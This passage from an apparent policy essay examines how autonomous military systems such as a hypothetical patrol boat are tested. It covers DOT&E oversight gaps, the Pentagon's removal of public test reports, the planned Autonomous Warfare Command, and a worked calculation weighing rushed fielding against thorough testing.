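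More worryingly, 10 of the 28 evaluations lacked enough data for a full assessment. Those 10 drew on early fielding and early operational tests, the kind of evidence a rapidly fielded autonomous boat would produce. DOT&E also wants the Pentagon to invest in credible synthetic ranges for autonomous systems. It reports a need for people who can analyse data from AI-enabled weapons, and plans to study where the recent reductions have left gaps in the wider test workforce.

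The patrol boat might never come under DOT&E oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner, and as of February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using it. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational tests. A programme can join the oversight list because of its cost, its military importance or the interest of senior officials, so a cheap boat could be left off unless someone argued that it was important. GAO asked Congress to consider explicitly requiring DOT&E, by law, to oversee middle-tier programmes.

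The public has also lost easy access to the results. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed DOT&E's annual reports from its public website in the summer of 2026, and that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is plausible, since AI can combine scattered details quickly, but the removed reports were unclassified, many had been public for years, and the watchdog group POGO has posted copies. Removing them therefore hides little from a determined enemy. Withholding new reports would leave allies, researchers and voters dependent on the Pentagon's own summaries. The law quoted in the Warren letter requires an unclassified version for Congress, so lawmakers should still receive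 one.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin its basic work by 1 October 2027, would add pressure to field such weapons quickly. Its approved mission, which Vincent quotes from the Pentagon memo, includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the command.

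A single command could improve testing by keeping one record of missed call-backs across the services, writing common orders for trials, and telling a Navy boat's engineers about a fault found in an Army truck. At present each programme may have to discover the same fault for itself.

The command could also make testing less independent. Its planners are due to discuss proposed purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. If Congress grants broad powers, the same four-star officer could buy a weapon, decide how much testing it needs, and be under orders to field it by a deadline. The milestones Vincent lists don't include testing. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving another organisation control over the unseen test cases and the final report.

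### Slow testing and rushed testing

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also puts people at risk. While testers spend a year on the patrol boat, sailors in crewed boats face the attack craft instead, and some may die. The results of a long test can also be out of date, because the enemy's craft and the boat's software will both have changed. Hegseth described the policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed programmes so that troops don't go without useful weapons.

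Opponents reply that the troops also bear the risk of a flawed weapon. The M16's malfunctions left soldiers without a working rifle in combat, and the Patriot crews of 2003 went to war with a system whose identification problem had already shown up in exercises. Rushing can also lose time. If the boat sinks a fishing vessel in its first month, the navy may have to withdraw the whole fleet, and crews may refuse to rely on the repaired version. An enemy who finds the fault before the navy does can exploit it in every boat at once.

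The disagreement depends on how long a hidden fault would go unnoticed in service, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the boat is sound and saves two lives a month, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and loses six. A three-month trial would reliably find the fault. Compared with waiting for the trial, fielding the boat immediately would save an expected 0.8 × 2 × 3 = 4.8 lives, but lose an expected 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 lives for every month that a fault went unnoticed. The expected loss would equal the expected gain if the fault took four months to notice. The navy should therefore field the boat now and watch it closely if service would expose the fault within weeks, but testing first would save more lives if the fault could stay hidden for a year.

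Missed call-backs are likely to stay hidden, because they happen when the boat is out of contact and may leave no witness. This is a reason to test interception without a link thoroughly, even in wartime. It is a much weaker reason to delay a boat that only follows and warns, since its mistakes are easier to see and usually less harmful. Staged authority lets the navy treat the two differently, but it does little for a ferry crew who need an interception before testing is finished.

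Testing may not be the main cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and argues that requiring mature technology could speed up delivery. If a boat's sensors don't work yet, cancelling its trial only delays finding that out until the boat is in use at sea.

Tests can also become faster without becoming weaker. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an earlier report with the same title as the audit of DOT&E, recommended involving testers when a programme plans its purchases, testing in repeated short rounds, using digital twins, and getting continual feedback from users. For the patrol boat, testers could write the call-back cases while engineers were still designing the software, then run them overnight after each update. DOT&E wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation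 between developers' and operational tests. Sharing data would save time, but developers still must not see the cases that decide the final result.

The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the Warren letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.
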